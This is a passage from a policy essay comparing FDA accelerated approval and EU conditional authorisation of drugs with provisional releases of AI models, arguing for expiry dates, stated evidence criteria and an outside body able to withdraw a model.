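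In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The FDA must set conditions for the trial, which can include target dates, and companies must report progress about every six months. Congress also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Starting the trial early matters because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Similarly, once every hospital has an AI model, researchers have no comparable hospitals without it.

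The EU's counterpart is conditional authorisation, which dates to 2005 according to *Non-standard marketing authorisations*, an EUPATI course for patients. Unlike with an authorisation in exceptional circumstances, regulators expect the company to supply the missing data eventually. A conditional authorisation lasts one year at a time, so the company must keep applying for renewal.

Evidence has been slow to arrive even with an annual deadline. In its review of the first ten years, the European Medicines Agency counted 30 conditional authorisations. Eleven had become standard ones, companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. But the deadline makes it easier to act on bad results. The EU conditionally authorised Blenrep, a drug for a blood cancer called multiple myeloma, in 2020. A later trial failed to show that it worked better than an existing treatment,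 and in February 2024 the European Commission declined to renew the authorisation. The drug later did well in combination with other medicines, and the EU authorised that use in 2025, so a product can lose provisional approval and still prove useful.

### What makes a release provisional

Calling a release provisional changes little unless it has an expiry date. Otherwise, somebody has to prove that the release should end, and every delay favours the developer, as it did the maker of Makena. An expiry date requires the developer to produce its evidence in time or lose permission. The date should depend on how soon the harm would show. A month may be enough to find common errors in a chatbot, but a one-month permit would not protect against a biological attack that takes two years to prepare.

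The developer also has to name the evidence it will deliver and the results that would lead it to widen, continue or end the release. Anthropic reported on Glasswing about six weeks before its self-imposed deadline. But it did not say how many flaws maintainers should have patched, or how well the safeguards should have resisted attack, before the public got a model of the same class. A developer running a hospital trial could be more specific. It might give 20 hospitals access until 1 June, keep 20 similar hospitals waiting, and promise to report by 1 May how the two groups compare. Access would end if doctors with the model made serious errors more often than doctors without it. It would also end on 1 June if the comparison was late or inconclusive, unless an outside reviewer approved an extension.

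Finally, someone must be able and willing to withdraw the model. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, but would lose revenue and anger customers by doing so. An outside body with the legal power to order a withdrawal does not have that conflict of interest, though the Fable 5 case suggests that it should publish its reasons and the standard it applies. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so no expiry date or review can make their release provisional.

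Withdrawal also becomes harder as people come to depend on a model, which is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work cannot easily give up the model, even if its contract requires it to. Developers can reduce this problem by requiring early users to keep a working alternative. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could still use the company's older models.
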